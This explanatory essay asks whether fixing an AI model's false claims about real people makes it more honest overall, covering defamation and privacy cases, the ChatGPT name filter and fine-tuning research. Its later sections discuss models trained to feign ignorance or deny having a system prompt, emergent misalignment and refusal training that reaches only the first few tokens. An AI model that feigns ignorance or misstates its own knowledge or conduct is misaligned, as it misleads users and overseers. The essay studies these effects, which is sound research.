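# Whether training away false claims about people makes AI models more honest in general

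## False claims about people, the ways developers fix them, and what honesty means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, sometimes state falsehoods about real people. They get birthdays wrong, credit people with jobs they never held and, in the worst cases, attribute crimes to people who committed none. A fluent statement that a model produces without support in fact or in its sources is usually called a hallucination. Developers can block the text before a user sees it, train the model to decline the topic, try to remove or replace what the model has stored about the person, or train it to write more accurate biographies. These are all person-level fixes, meaning changes a developer makes to stop an AI system from stating falsehoods about particular people.

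A fix can stop a model from making false claims about people and still leave it unclear what the model learned. The model may have learned a general habit of stating only what it has grounds for, or it may merely have stopped producing one kind of sentence. It may also have learned to claim ignorance of information it still has stored, which would make it less honest. A user who asks about those people may see much the same behaviour in all three cases, but the difference matters to someone who relies on the model for medical information or for an account of its own work.

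### How a model comes to state falsehoods about a person

Developers first train a model to predict text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next in the passage gets a higher probability. To answer a question, the model produces a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Neither training nor answering includes a step that compares a sentence with a record of what happened. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, quotes OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT as "predicting the next most likely words that might appear in response to each prompt".

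A model can learn the form of a biography more easily than it can get the facts right. Thousands of biographies cover birth, education, career and honours in roughly the same order, so a model can pick up the pattern without knowing much about any one person. After the words "was born on", a date is by far the most likely continuation, whether or not the model has seen that person's birth date.

A model will have seen a head of state's birthday many times in its training text. But most people appear there rarely or never, and many facts about them are arbitrary. No one can work out a birthday from a name, for example, so if the model hasn't stored it, any date it gives is a guess. noyb's 2024 complaint concerned this kind of error. A public figure asked ChatGPT for his own birthday, and it repeatedly gave wrong information instead of saying that it lacked the data.

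In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), the privacy lawyers Meyerdierks and Jansen stress that hallucinations are new content generated by the model rather than copies of incorrect training data. If that is right for a given case, the developer has no false document to find and delete. As a general rule it seems too strong, since an investigator can trace parts of some false answers to their sources.

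One such source of error is confusion between people. Many AI systems search the web before they answer. They retrieve pages that match a name and some attributes, such as a profession, institution or city, and write one continuous account from whatever they find. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes a German case of September 2026 involving Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of its search engine. It told people who asked why a chief physician had left his post that he faced a serious criminal allegation. The court proceedings behind the answer were real but involved a different man who was also a former university professor. The Regional Court of Aachen could confirm the mix-up from its own records. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on an American blog written mostly by law professors, describes an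 earlier suit, Battle v. Microsoft, similarly, as the merging of two unrelated documents about people with similar names. The plaintiff in the two suits that the post itself covers alleges a milder error, in which Google's and X's systems summarised real documents about him but overstated what a court had found.

Errors that come from retrieval need a different fix from errors in the weights. A model with no false information about the physician in its weights could still have produced the Aachen answer.

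Training after the prediction stage can make the problem worse. Developers tune and compare models on questions with known answers, and a common scoring method gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores better on average than "I don't know".

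Suppose instead that the marker deducts *k* points for a wrong answer. The expected score for a guess is now *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). With a deduction of one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right; with a deduction of three points, the threshold is 75%. More data about one person would not change the incentive to guess, but a change in the marking might, and it would apply to every subject on which the model is unsure. This is probably the best reason to expect that some fixes could have effects well beyond the person who complained.

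### Pressure from courts and regulators

Developers have legal as well as commercial reasons to fix false claims about people, although the law is far from settled. In the fullest early decision in the United States, Walters v. OpenAI, the court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Walters, a Georgia radio host, had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had committed a financial crime. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, the court held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the statement as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate output. It also found no negligence, after an expert witness for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. The journalist never published the claim, and Walters testified that it had done him no actual damage, which also weakened his case.

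Starbuck v. Google, in Delaware, has gone better for the plaintiff so far. The conservative commentator Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products made many false accusations against him, often of crimes, and Google does not contend that they were true. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* sets out her reasoning. She distinguished Walters because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, which had not yet happened in Delaware. Delaware law also does not require proof that a recipient believed the false statement. The complaint neither identified nor attached Google's disclaimers, so the judge left their effect for a later stage.

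The ruling is only weak evidence of who will win, because at this stage a Delaware plaintiff only has to allege facts that are conceivable. That is a lower bar than the plausibility that federal courts require. There appears to have been no later ruling in the case as of mid-October 2026.

One piece of the alleged evidence bears more on honesty than on defamation. Starbuck says that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could hardly call the system unreliable about him and then rely on its output about itself. The judge accepted only that the figure was possible. There is good reason to doubt it, because a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to a log of other people's conversations. The figure may well be another hallucination, about the system's own conduct.

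A federal case in Illinois raises the question of whether a false claim stays fixed. The author James Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, wrongly described him as serving a life sentence. A judge let part of the suit proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that such statements first appeared in May 2025 and appeared again in the summer of 2026, long after he says he told Google of the error. No court has yet tested these allegations.

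German courts disagree about whether AI Overviews are Google's own statements. The Aachen court ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of the answer about the physician, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, though Google can still challenge the order. According to Search Engine Journal, the court relied on a May ruling from Munich that treated the overviews as Google's own, while a Berlin court took the opposite view in a June trademark case. The summary in the Berlin case had repeated its sources accurately, so the courts may disagree less than they appear to.

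Data-protection law comes closer to regulating what the model itself contains. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that personal data be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. noyb relied on both provisions in the birthday complaint, which it filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024. By noyb's account, OpenAI refused the man's request to correct or erase the date because correction was not possible. The company said it could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

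*Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?*, published on the technology blog Techdirt, rejects the premise of the complaint, arguing that ChatGPT guesses at a response and that there is no stored data to correct. The disagreement is partly empirical. If a model returns the same wrong date however the user phrases the question, something in its weights works like a stored fact, whatever its legal status. If the date changes from one attempt to the next, there is no single error to correct, and the better remedy is a model that says it does not know. noyb's report that ChatGPT "repeatedly" gave incorrect information fits either case.

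The second noyb complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a ChatGPT story in which a real man had committed a grave crime that never took place. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children, so it plainly referred to him. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that the false answer stopped once ChatGPT began to search the web for information about people, but objects that the falsehood may remain in the model. It asks the regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the complaint, according to Meyerdierks and Jansen.

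Since 2024, OpenAI has gained more ways to deal with false claims about people. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that Canadian privacy regulators concluded in 2026 that the company had broken the law, and that one of their criticisms was that users could not correct or delete their data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* also notes improvements. OpenAI can now keep specific details about a public figure out of ChatGPT's answers while leaving other information available, and it handles correction requests by using web search so that the model can draw on current public information about the person. Both measures change what users read, but they don't necessarily change what the model has stored, which was noyb's original objection.

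### Five kinds of fix

The simplest fix is an output filter, which is software outside the model that blocks or cuts off any text containing a listed string, as ChatGPT once did with a few names. The filter does not change the model's weights.

Developers create a trained refusal by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it openly declines to discuss a person or a kind of claim, until it does so on its own.

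Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. It is hard to tell whether the training has removed the knowledge or only stopped the model from expressing it.

A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a model's weights that replaces one stored fact with another, such as a wrong employer with the right one. This requires a fairly definite stored fact, which the model may not have if its claim about the person was a guess.

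In accuracy training, developers fine-tune a model to make fewer false statements across a whole class of answers. They often use preference training, in which they train the model on pairs of answers to favour the one marked better. For biographies, that would be the answer with fewer errors or unsupported claims.

Web search does not fit neatly among these methods because it changes the model's input when it answers, but not its weights. A developer may use several methods at once, and outsiders often cannot tell which one produced a change in a commercial chatbot.

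### Accuracy and honesty

A model's statements are accurate if they match the world, and honest if they match what the model internally treats as true, including what it treats as true about its own knowledge. People treat the two as the same in ordinary speech, because someone who keeps saying false things often turns out to be lying. Repeated false statements are much weaker evidence of dishonesty in a language model.

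Marta Elling is an invented person who designs bridges for a living. The table gives four answers a model might return when a user asks what she does. "Believes" here means what the model internally treats as true, though it is disputed whether models contain anything so orderly.

| What the model believes | What it says | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elling is an engineer | "She is an engineer" | Yes | Yes |
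| Elling is an architect | "She is an architect" | No | Yes |
| Elling is an engineer | "She is an architect" | No | No |
| Elling is an engineer | "I don't know" | No false claim about Elling, but a false one about the model | No |

Elling would have the same complaint about the second and third answers. A court would also treat them alike, because defamation law considers the developer's state of mind, not the model's. But the two models need different fixes. The second needs better information, while the third already has the right information but gives a different answer, so teaching it more facts about Elling would not help.

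The "I don't know" in the last row is feigned ignorance, because the model claims not to know something it still knows. The same answer is honest when the model really lacks the information, and users should want to hear it more often in that case. An open refusal ("I won't discuss private individuals") can also be honest, because it makes no claim about what the model knows. But feigned and real ignorance look the same from outside, and both would score well on a test that counts only false statements about people.

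The table leaves out the possibility that a model believes Elling is an architect but says "engineer" because fine-tuning attached that word to her name. That answer would be accurate but dishonest. A shallow correction could produce something close to this, where the model states her profession correctly but the old belief still shapes its other answers about her.

A fix for false claims about a particular person can make a model more accurate without changing how honest it is, and an output filter does this almost by design. A fix can even make the model less honest while improving its accuracy about the person. If a developer trains a model to deny all knowledge of Elling, the model stops making false claims about her but now misrepresents what it knows.

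### How far a fix reaches

The reach of a fix is how far its effect extends beyond the examples the developer used. Suppose a model has been falsely telling users that Elling lost her engineering licence for misconduct, and the developer trains it to stop. The fix could change the model's behaviour at any of five levels.

1. The same claim, reworded or translated. The model no longer repeats the accusation when a user asks in Norwegian, or asks why Elling had to give up her practice.
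2. The consequences of the claim. Asked whether Elling may sign off the plans for a bridge, the model answers as though she still has her licence.
3. Other people. The model makes fewer unfounded accusations against engineers, or anyone else, who never appeared in the training examples.
4. Other subjects. The model also invents fewer court rulings, drug doses or historical dates.
5. Honesty in general. What the model says matches what it internally treats as true across the board, including when it describes its own knowledge or conduct.

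Even the first level can be hard to achieve. The Aachen order lists three versions of one answer, and a model can generate many more. Keene's complaint alleges that the claim about a life sentence came back a year later in slightly different words. It is unclear whether Google had applied any fix in the meantime, so his case is not evidence that a fix failed, but it illustrates how such a failure would look to the person concerned.

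The levels are ordered from near to far, but a model can reach a farther level without reaching every nearer one. For example, a model that refuses to discuss any private individual has changed its behaviour towards other people, which is the third level, but it may still reason from the false claim about Elling when a question leaves out her name. If training on Elling makes a model say "I don't know" about thousands of other people, the effect is broad, but the answer is honest only for the people the model knows nothing about.

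The step from the fourth level to the fifth is larger than it appears in the list. A model could become accurate on every subject its developers test just by having better information or abstaining more readily. Evidence about honesty has to come from cases where what the model says could differ from what it holds to be true. These are questions where it has a fact stored and some pressure to say otherwise, or questions about itself. A biography test that only checks statements against the public record does not create such cases.

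## Four views of what a fix teaches the model

People who write about fine-tuning, AI honesty and defamation law hold roughly four views of how much a model learns when a developer corrects it. On the suppression view, a fix changes what the model says after certain prompts and little else. On the spread view, training against one kind of falsehood also makes the model more truthful about other things. On the harm view, a fix that trains a model to deny knowledge it still has teaches it to say what it does not believe, and it may then do so on other subjects. On the sufficiency view, a fix is enough if the model stops making the false statement, whatever it learned.

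Suppression, spread and harm are claims about models, while sufficiency is mainly a claim about what a developer owes the injured person, so someone can hold it along with any of the other three. Few of the sources for these arguments deal with false claims about people, and several support only one step of an argument.

### Suppression

The argument for suppression starts from how fine-tuning works. Each training example pairs a prompt with a desired answer. If the model gives that answer probability *p*, its error on the example (the "loss") is −log *p*, which falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and very little loss remains once the model reliably produces the desired answer.

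Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "I don't know" when users ask about Marta Elling, the invented engineer whom the model falsely accuses of misconduct. The loss would be equally low whether the model had lost the false information, learned not to accuse anyone without grounds, or merely learned to say "I don't know" after her name. The last is probably the smallest change, so training is likely to produce it first. This is only a rule of thumb, but it explains why good answers on the training prompts are weak evidence of a deeper change.

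Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) call such a small change a "wrapper" in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. From experiments on artificial, precisely specified tasks, they concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters the capabilities a model acquired in pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text, and that the wrapper only makes those capabilities appear to have changed. They also found that a little further training on a related task could revive a hidden capability. If a false claim about Elling is only hidden by a wrapper, a later update for an unrelated reason could bring it back.

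A survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), lists several other studies with the same theory. It also cites earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning moves a model's weights only within a region that pretraining has already determined, which is a reason to expect old knowledge to survive. But the survey also cites a finding that fine-tuning sometimes adds new capabilities, which a thin wrapper would not explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the wrapper idea for safety training, but also describes models that resisted malicious fine-tuning after their developers had built safety into pretraining itself.

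A shallow change can be broad, though. Fine-tuning for a polite tone may be shallow in Jain and colleagues' sense and still affect every answer the model gives. To support the suppression view, one has to show both that fine-tuning adds a wrapper and that the wrapper operates only on prompts that resemble the training examples.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, make that further claim about training a model to say "I don't know". In their preliminary experiments, such training tended to build "only a superficial lexical mapping" between certain trigger patterns and the phrase, and the model often failed to abstain when they reworded the question. They present their own method as a partial remedy. It trains the model's internal state on the forgotten topics rather than its wording.

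*Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that accuracy training on biographies could fail on other subjects. The tuning may be "particularly superficial", so that the model answers other questions much as it did before. Or the model may learn an irrelevant feature of the better biographies, such as vague praise, and use it where a user wanted a specific fact. Yuan and colleagues think superficial tuning is the main problem and attribute it to a training signal that is too coarse. Marking one whole biography as better than another does not show the model which birth date or film credit was wrong. If they are right, a signal about individual facts should carry over better to other subjects. Their account therefore supports the suppression view of the usual method, which compares whole biographies, but not of accuracy training in general.

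*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) attributes the dishonesty of some fine-tuned models to a damaged ability to express the limits of their knowledge, even though the models can still recognize those limits. This fits the suppression view, that training mostly changes what a model says. The paper also suggests that a fairly small repair could restore honest answers, because the information they depend on is still there.

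### Spread

The argument that a fix will spread to other subjects starts from that surviving information. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers report that these differ consistently between statements the model treats as true and those it treats as false, and between questions it can answer and those it cannot. If the model uses the same internal distinction for birthdays, drug doses and court rulings, training it to rely on that distinction for birthdays should also change its answers about doses and rulings.

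The argument from economy seems to favour suppression, but it may favour spread when the training set is large and varied. To fix a claim about one complainant, the model need only learn one link between a name and a phrase. For thousands of people with different careers, it would need thousands of such links, whereas a single rule ("give a date only when the internal signs of knowing it are strong") would cover them all. Accuracy training across many biographies therefore has a better chance of spreading than a fix for one person.

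Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, defend an important premise of this view. They argue that models give confident false answers because training and testing reward guessing, even though the models' activations already separate questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. They therefore train part of the model to use this separation directly, and report that the model learns to abstain even on unfamiliar kinds of question. They do not claim that the same training would stop a model from stating something it internally represents as false.

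A fix could also spread by changing the character that a model presents to its users. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Developers should therefore ask what a trained behaviour implies about the assistant's character. Someone who readily admits not knowing a stranger's birthday would probably also admit not knowing a drug dose. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites earlier work that fits this idea, in which fine-tuning on one set of facts made a model more truthful about unrelated facts. The suggested explanation is a shift towards a broadly "truthful" persona.

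None of these authors claims that correcting statements about people makes a model honest in general, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, conclude that models have some representations of truth that apply across many domains and others that are specific to one. If biography training mainly changes a domain-specific representation, its effects may not extend to other domains. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that more capable models get more facts right without necessarily being more honest under pressure. That result comes from comparing different models, not from measuring the effect of accuracy training, but it counts against assuming that greater accuracy brings greater honesty.

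### Harm

The persona account also gives the clearest argument that a fix could make a model less honest. *The persona selection model*, the full post behind Anthropic's summary, describes a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) secret. The developer could train the model to say that it has no system prompt, or to say that it cannot disclose the contents. Both answers keep the secret, but only the denial is untruthful. The post predicts that training on the denial would give the assistant a persona more willing to lie, and it recommends the open refusal.

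They describe training as a way of updating a probability distribution over personas. If *x* is a prompt and *y* the answer the developer rewards, Bayes' rule gives

P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona).

A persona gains probability if it was more likely than the others to give the rewarded answer. Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose the model starts with a 95% probability that the assistant is candid and a 5% probability that it covers things up. If the assistant knows who Elling is, the candid persona would say "I don't know who she is" 1% of the time, and the one that covers things up would say it 50% of the time. After one training example that rewards this answer, the probability of the persona that covers things up rises from 5% to about 72%, because 0.05 × 0.5 is about 2.6 times 0.95 × 0.01. If the developer instead rewards "I won't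 discuss private individuals", and both personas are equally likely to say that, the probabilities don't change.

Training does not actually perform this calculation, and each example usually has a much smaller effect. The example also leaves out a persona, a candid assistant that has never heard of Elling. This persona would say "I don't know" almost every time, so training could favour it without teaching the model anything about lying. The persona would be harder to sustain if the model still discussed Elling's bridges when a user left out her name. A developer could avoid this problem by actually removing the information, which would make the denial true.

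The same reasoning appears in research on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that sometimes follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an "inference" account, in which the model treats the bad examples as evidence about who wrote them. The model uses its picture of the author everywhere, so revising that picture changes its answers everywhere. Context matters a great deal on this account. Insecure code presented as material for a security course is poor evidence of a malicious author, and training on it mostly does not cause the broad bad behaviour. By analogy, a false "I don't know" might do less damage if the training prompts openly asked the model to play someone who had never heard of Elling.

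In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), the independent researcher DeTure applies the argument to models that deny having preferences or experiences. DeTure argues that if teaching a model to misrepresent one class of its own states works like narrow misalignment training, the dishonesty should generalise to its other self-reports. The study measures how often models make such denials, but not whether the training behind them damaged honesty elsewhere. It is also disputed whether denials of consciousness are false. A denial of knowledge about Elling would be a clearer case, because researchers can check whether the model still has the information.

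Gu and colleagues support only the first step in the argument for harm. They count an "I don't know" that hides retained knowledge as dishonest, but do not claim that the lesson spreads to other subjects. Researchers also disagree about how robust such spreading is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the broad effects of narrow training were brittle and may partly reflect superficial features of the data, such as answer length.

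The objection is to training a denial that is untrue, so it does not apply to output filters or open refusals.

### Sufficiency

A person whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime wants it to stop. For that person, a narrow fix can succeed without making the model more honest in general, much as a newspaper's correction can succeed without improving its other articles. A narrow fix is also quick, and it leaves the model useful for everyone else.

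The law professor Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, comes closest to this view. Part of the draft, published on The Volokh Conspiracy as *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, sets out what he calls a notice-and-blocking model. An AI company is unlikely to know in advance that its program will defame a particular person. But once that person points out, for example, that a quotation does not appear in the article the program cites, someone at the company can check. If the complaint is right, the company then knows that its program is communicating a falsehood. It can add the assertion to a table of blocked statements and have software compare the model's output with the table, with "no need to try to adjust the LLM itself".

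Volokh admits that the filter would block some harmless mentions of the person and miss some rewordings of the accusation. He accepts this because the company would only have to take reasonable steps. He adds that most of the damage to a reputation happens when people ask about someone by name to learn the truth, and that the few who work around a filter will probably realise that what they get is unreliable. He compares a company that ignores a complaint with a reporter who hears that a story is false and publishes it without checking, which American courts can treat as reckless disregard for the truth. He makes an exception for genuine factual disputes. If a model accurately reports a credible source's allegation, he is inclined to think the company should not have to investigate who is right.

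Volokh argues that reasonable blocking after notice is necessary and sufficient to avoid liability for *knowing* defamation. But in the United States a private person may also be able to sue for negligence, and for those cases he considers wider precautions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests that a program might automatically recheck any output that seems to accuse someone of misconduct, or stop using quotation marks if its quotations are usually wrong. Such measures would protect people who have never complained, so his view of what a developer may owe goes beyond blocking one statement.

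Volokh does see a problem with asking too much of AI companies. In another part of the draft, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he sets out a possible free-speech argument against broad negligence liability. A reporter can take extra care over one story about a private person, but an AI company may have no equivalent way to check each answer. Notice and blocking avoids that difficulty because the complainant identifies the error. Volokh would consider extending it beyond reputations, for instance to a made-up quotation from a reputable medical source, but the company would still be blocking a specific falsehood after someone reports it.

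Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* comes close to this position on cost, accepting that blocking names may be the cheapest way for companies to avoid nuisance legal threats. But it rejects the conclusion, calling the practice neither sustainable nor sensible. The article would place liability on users who publish false output without checking it. That would relieve the developer of most of the duty to fix anything, which differs from the view that a narrow fix fulfils the duty.

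### Where the views part

The suppression and spread views differ on whether training changes something local to the prompts or something the model uses for many subjects. The answer may depend on how the developer trains the model. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that lessons spread more widely when researchers first brought the training context closer to the model's default persona, so a fix taught in ordinary conversation might spread further than one taught under special instructions. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, when researchers fine-tuned whole models, adjusting the usual training settings generally could not limit spread without also limiting how well the model learned the intended behaviour. Updating only the last few layers reduced harmful spread. Neither paper studies corrections to biographies, but both make it less likely that one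 view is right for every fix.

The harm view also depends on whether the model still believes what it denies and whether training treats the denial as a sign of a dishonest character. The spread and harm views both expect a narrow lesson to generalize. Both can be right if honest abstentions improve a model and false ones make it worse.

The disagreement with the sufficiency view is mostly about the purpose of a fix, so better evidence about activations would not settle it. Someone who holds that view still has a reason to consider harm when choosing a method, because a filter and a trained denial may satisfy the same complainant but harm other users to very different degrees.

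The table shows what each of the four arguments implies at each of the five levels of reach. The harm column covers the case where the developer has trained a false "I don't know", and the sufficiency column covers the case where the developer uses an output filter. The entries are inferences, because none of the authors makes predictions at all five levels.

| Level | Suppression | Spread | Harm | Sufficiency |
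|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same claim, reworded | Stops only near the training wording | Mostly stops | Gives way to a false denial | Mostly stops, with some misses |
| Consequences of the claim | Old claim still shapes answers | Improve if the claim was a guess; a stored error may survive | Hidden information still shapes answers | No change needed unless the accusation reappears |
| Other people | Little change | Fewer unfounded claims | More false denials | No change until they complain |
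| Other subjects | Little change | Fewer inventions | More untruthful answers | No change without a specific complaint |
| Honesty in general | No change | Improves | Worsens | No change, and none required |

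## Refusals and filters tied to a name

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it could not write the name "David Mayer". A reply would start normally, then an error message would replace it. Within days, users had found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. This is probably the best-documented case of a developer using an output filter on particular people's names.

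### Where the block sat

The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes ChatGPT stopping partway through its answer and deleting the text it had already shown. The deletion and the stock error message suggest that separate software was checking the reply as the model produced it. A model that had learned to avoid the name would more likely have declined at the start, in wording that varied between attempts.

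Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names had no effect in OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' programs use its models, or in the Playground, its test site for developers. Together with the deleted replies, this makes a filter outside the model by far the most likely explanation, although OpenAI could have run differently trained models in the app and the API. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* mentions hard-coded filters but also suggests a link to "post-training interventions", which fits the evidence less well.

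The filter seems to have checked the model's output as well as the user's question. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes Zittrain, its director, as saying that ChatGPT broke down when the answer to a question was his name. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that roundabout requests to write Mayer's name ended in the same error. The filter also matched strings of letters rather than people. According to the Journal, ChatGPT readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild", though some users had guessed that the target was David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family.

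On this evidence, the block left the model itself unchanged. A company using the API in December 2024 could have received the same false claims about Turley that the filter kept out of ChatGPT. A filter in ChatGPT also wouldn't protect him in other products built on OpenAI's models. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley recalls that The Washington Post found Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, repeating ChatGPT's false story about him.

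### What OpenAI confirmed, and what it did not

OpenAI never explained the list. It first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, and later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It told The New York Times that it did not comment on individual cases (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024).

Ars Technica traced the filter to Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely accused him of a crime. OpenAI agreed that April to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica inferred that complaints about invented claims probably explained the other names too. Techdirt objected that this was speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it. OpenAI's silence is weak support,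 because the company was not discussing individual names with anyone.

There is fairly good evidence that Hood's threat led to the block on his name, since a Techdirt reader noticed the block about a month later. The reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. Turley had complained publicly, though he says OpenAI never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about using European law to have his data deleted. But Zittrain had made no complaint or request, and no one seems to know why Faber, a television news anchor, was on the list. Ars Technica also found that the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who was suing OpenAI at the time, did not trigger the block. So a public complaint seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for a block.

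When The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write Mayer's name, the chatbot said that it wasn't sure, and that it could normally mention any name. The second claim was false, since several other names still stopped it. But this is poor evidence of dishonesty, because the model probably had no information about software that acted on its output. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* quotes a different explanation from the chatbot, that continuous updates were filling gaps in its coverage, which also looks like a guess.

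OpenAI had lifted the block on "David Mayer" by 3 December 2024, while the other five names still produced errors. It does not appear to have said whether or when it lifted the other blocks. In *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, the cartoonist Rall claims that ChatGPT later refused to name him after he wrote a newspaper article about its false statements. He says a colleague had a long conversation about him with ChatGPT in which it declined to write his name. No one seems to have checked his claim independently. The 2024 filter ended the chat, so if Rall's account is right, OpenAI may have used a different method in his case. The tool that Canadian regulators described in 2026 is also narrower than a block on a whole name, since it withholds particular details about a public figure.

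### People with the same name

One David Mayer was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. According to The New York Times, he spent his last years dealing with cancelled travel and frozen payments because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether his troubles were connected to the block. If they were, the filter repeated the original mistake of treating everyone with the same name as one person.

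Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people have that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a student called David Mayer and gets an error. It adds that ChatGPT probably couldn't answer questions about web pages that contained a blocked name, including the Ars Technica article. Reuben Binns, an Oxford researcher quoted in the Journal, thinks data protection needs some way to tell people with the same name apart. A filter that only compares strings can't do this, so the more common the complainant's name is, the more it affects other people who share it.

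The block also had a drawback for the people it may have been meant to protect. Turley writes that for more than a year, anyone who looked him up on ChatGPT got an error, which hid his real career along with the invented scandal.

### A fix that may have covered only text

In April 2025 Robby Starbuck, a commentator who is also suing Google, sued Meta in Delaware over false statements by its AI assistant (Starbuck v. Meta). He alleged that Meta fixed the assistant's text answers about him after he complained, but that its voice feature then made new false claims. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and conceded that the company's fix had not addressed the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on the allegation.

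Even if Starbuck's account is accurate, it does not show which kind of fix Meta had used. A filter on written replies might not have covered spoken ones. A refusal trained on typed questions might also have failed on transcribed speech, which tends to be looser and to contain misspelled names.

### How deep a trained refusal goes

A trained refusal changes the model's weights, so it could in principle apply in every product that uses the model. But Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly alters the first few tokens of an answer. They compared the chat versions of small Llama-2 and Gemma models, which are open models from Meta and Google, with the base versions, which had no safety training. They tested requests for harmful help rather than questions about people.

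On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then tested the effect of such openings on the base versions, which had no safety training. Without a supplied opening, the base versions of Llama and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the researchers started the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text that such an apology leads to a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect just by making the apology more likely.

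To see whether it had done so, they measured the difference between the chat and base models at each position in an answer. They took a harmful answer to each request, fed both models the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer, and compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible token at position *k*. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ P(*v*) ln [P(*v*) / Q(*v*)],

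where P(*v*) is the chat model's probability for token *v*, Q(*v*) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose there were only two possible tokens. If the chat model gave them 90% and 10% and the base model gave them 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76. If the chat model gave them 55% and 45% and the base model 50% each, it would be about 0.005.

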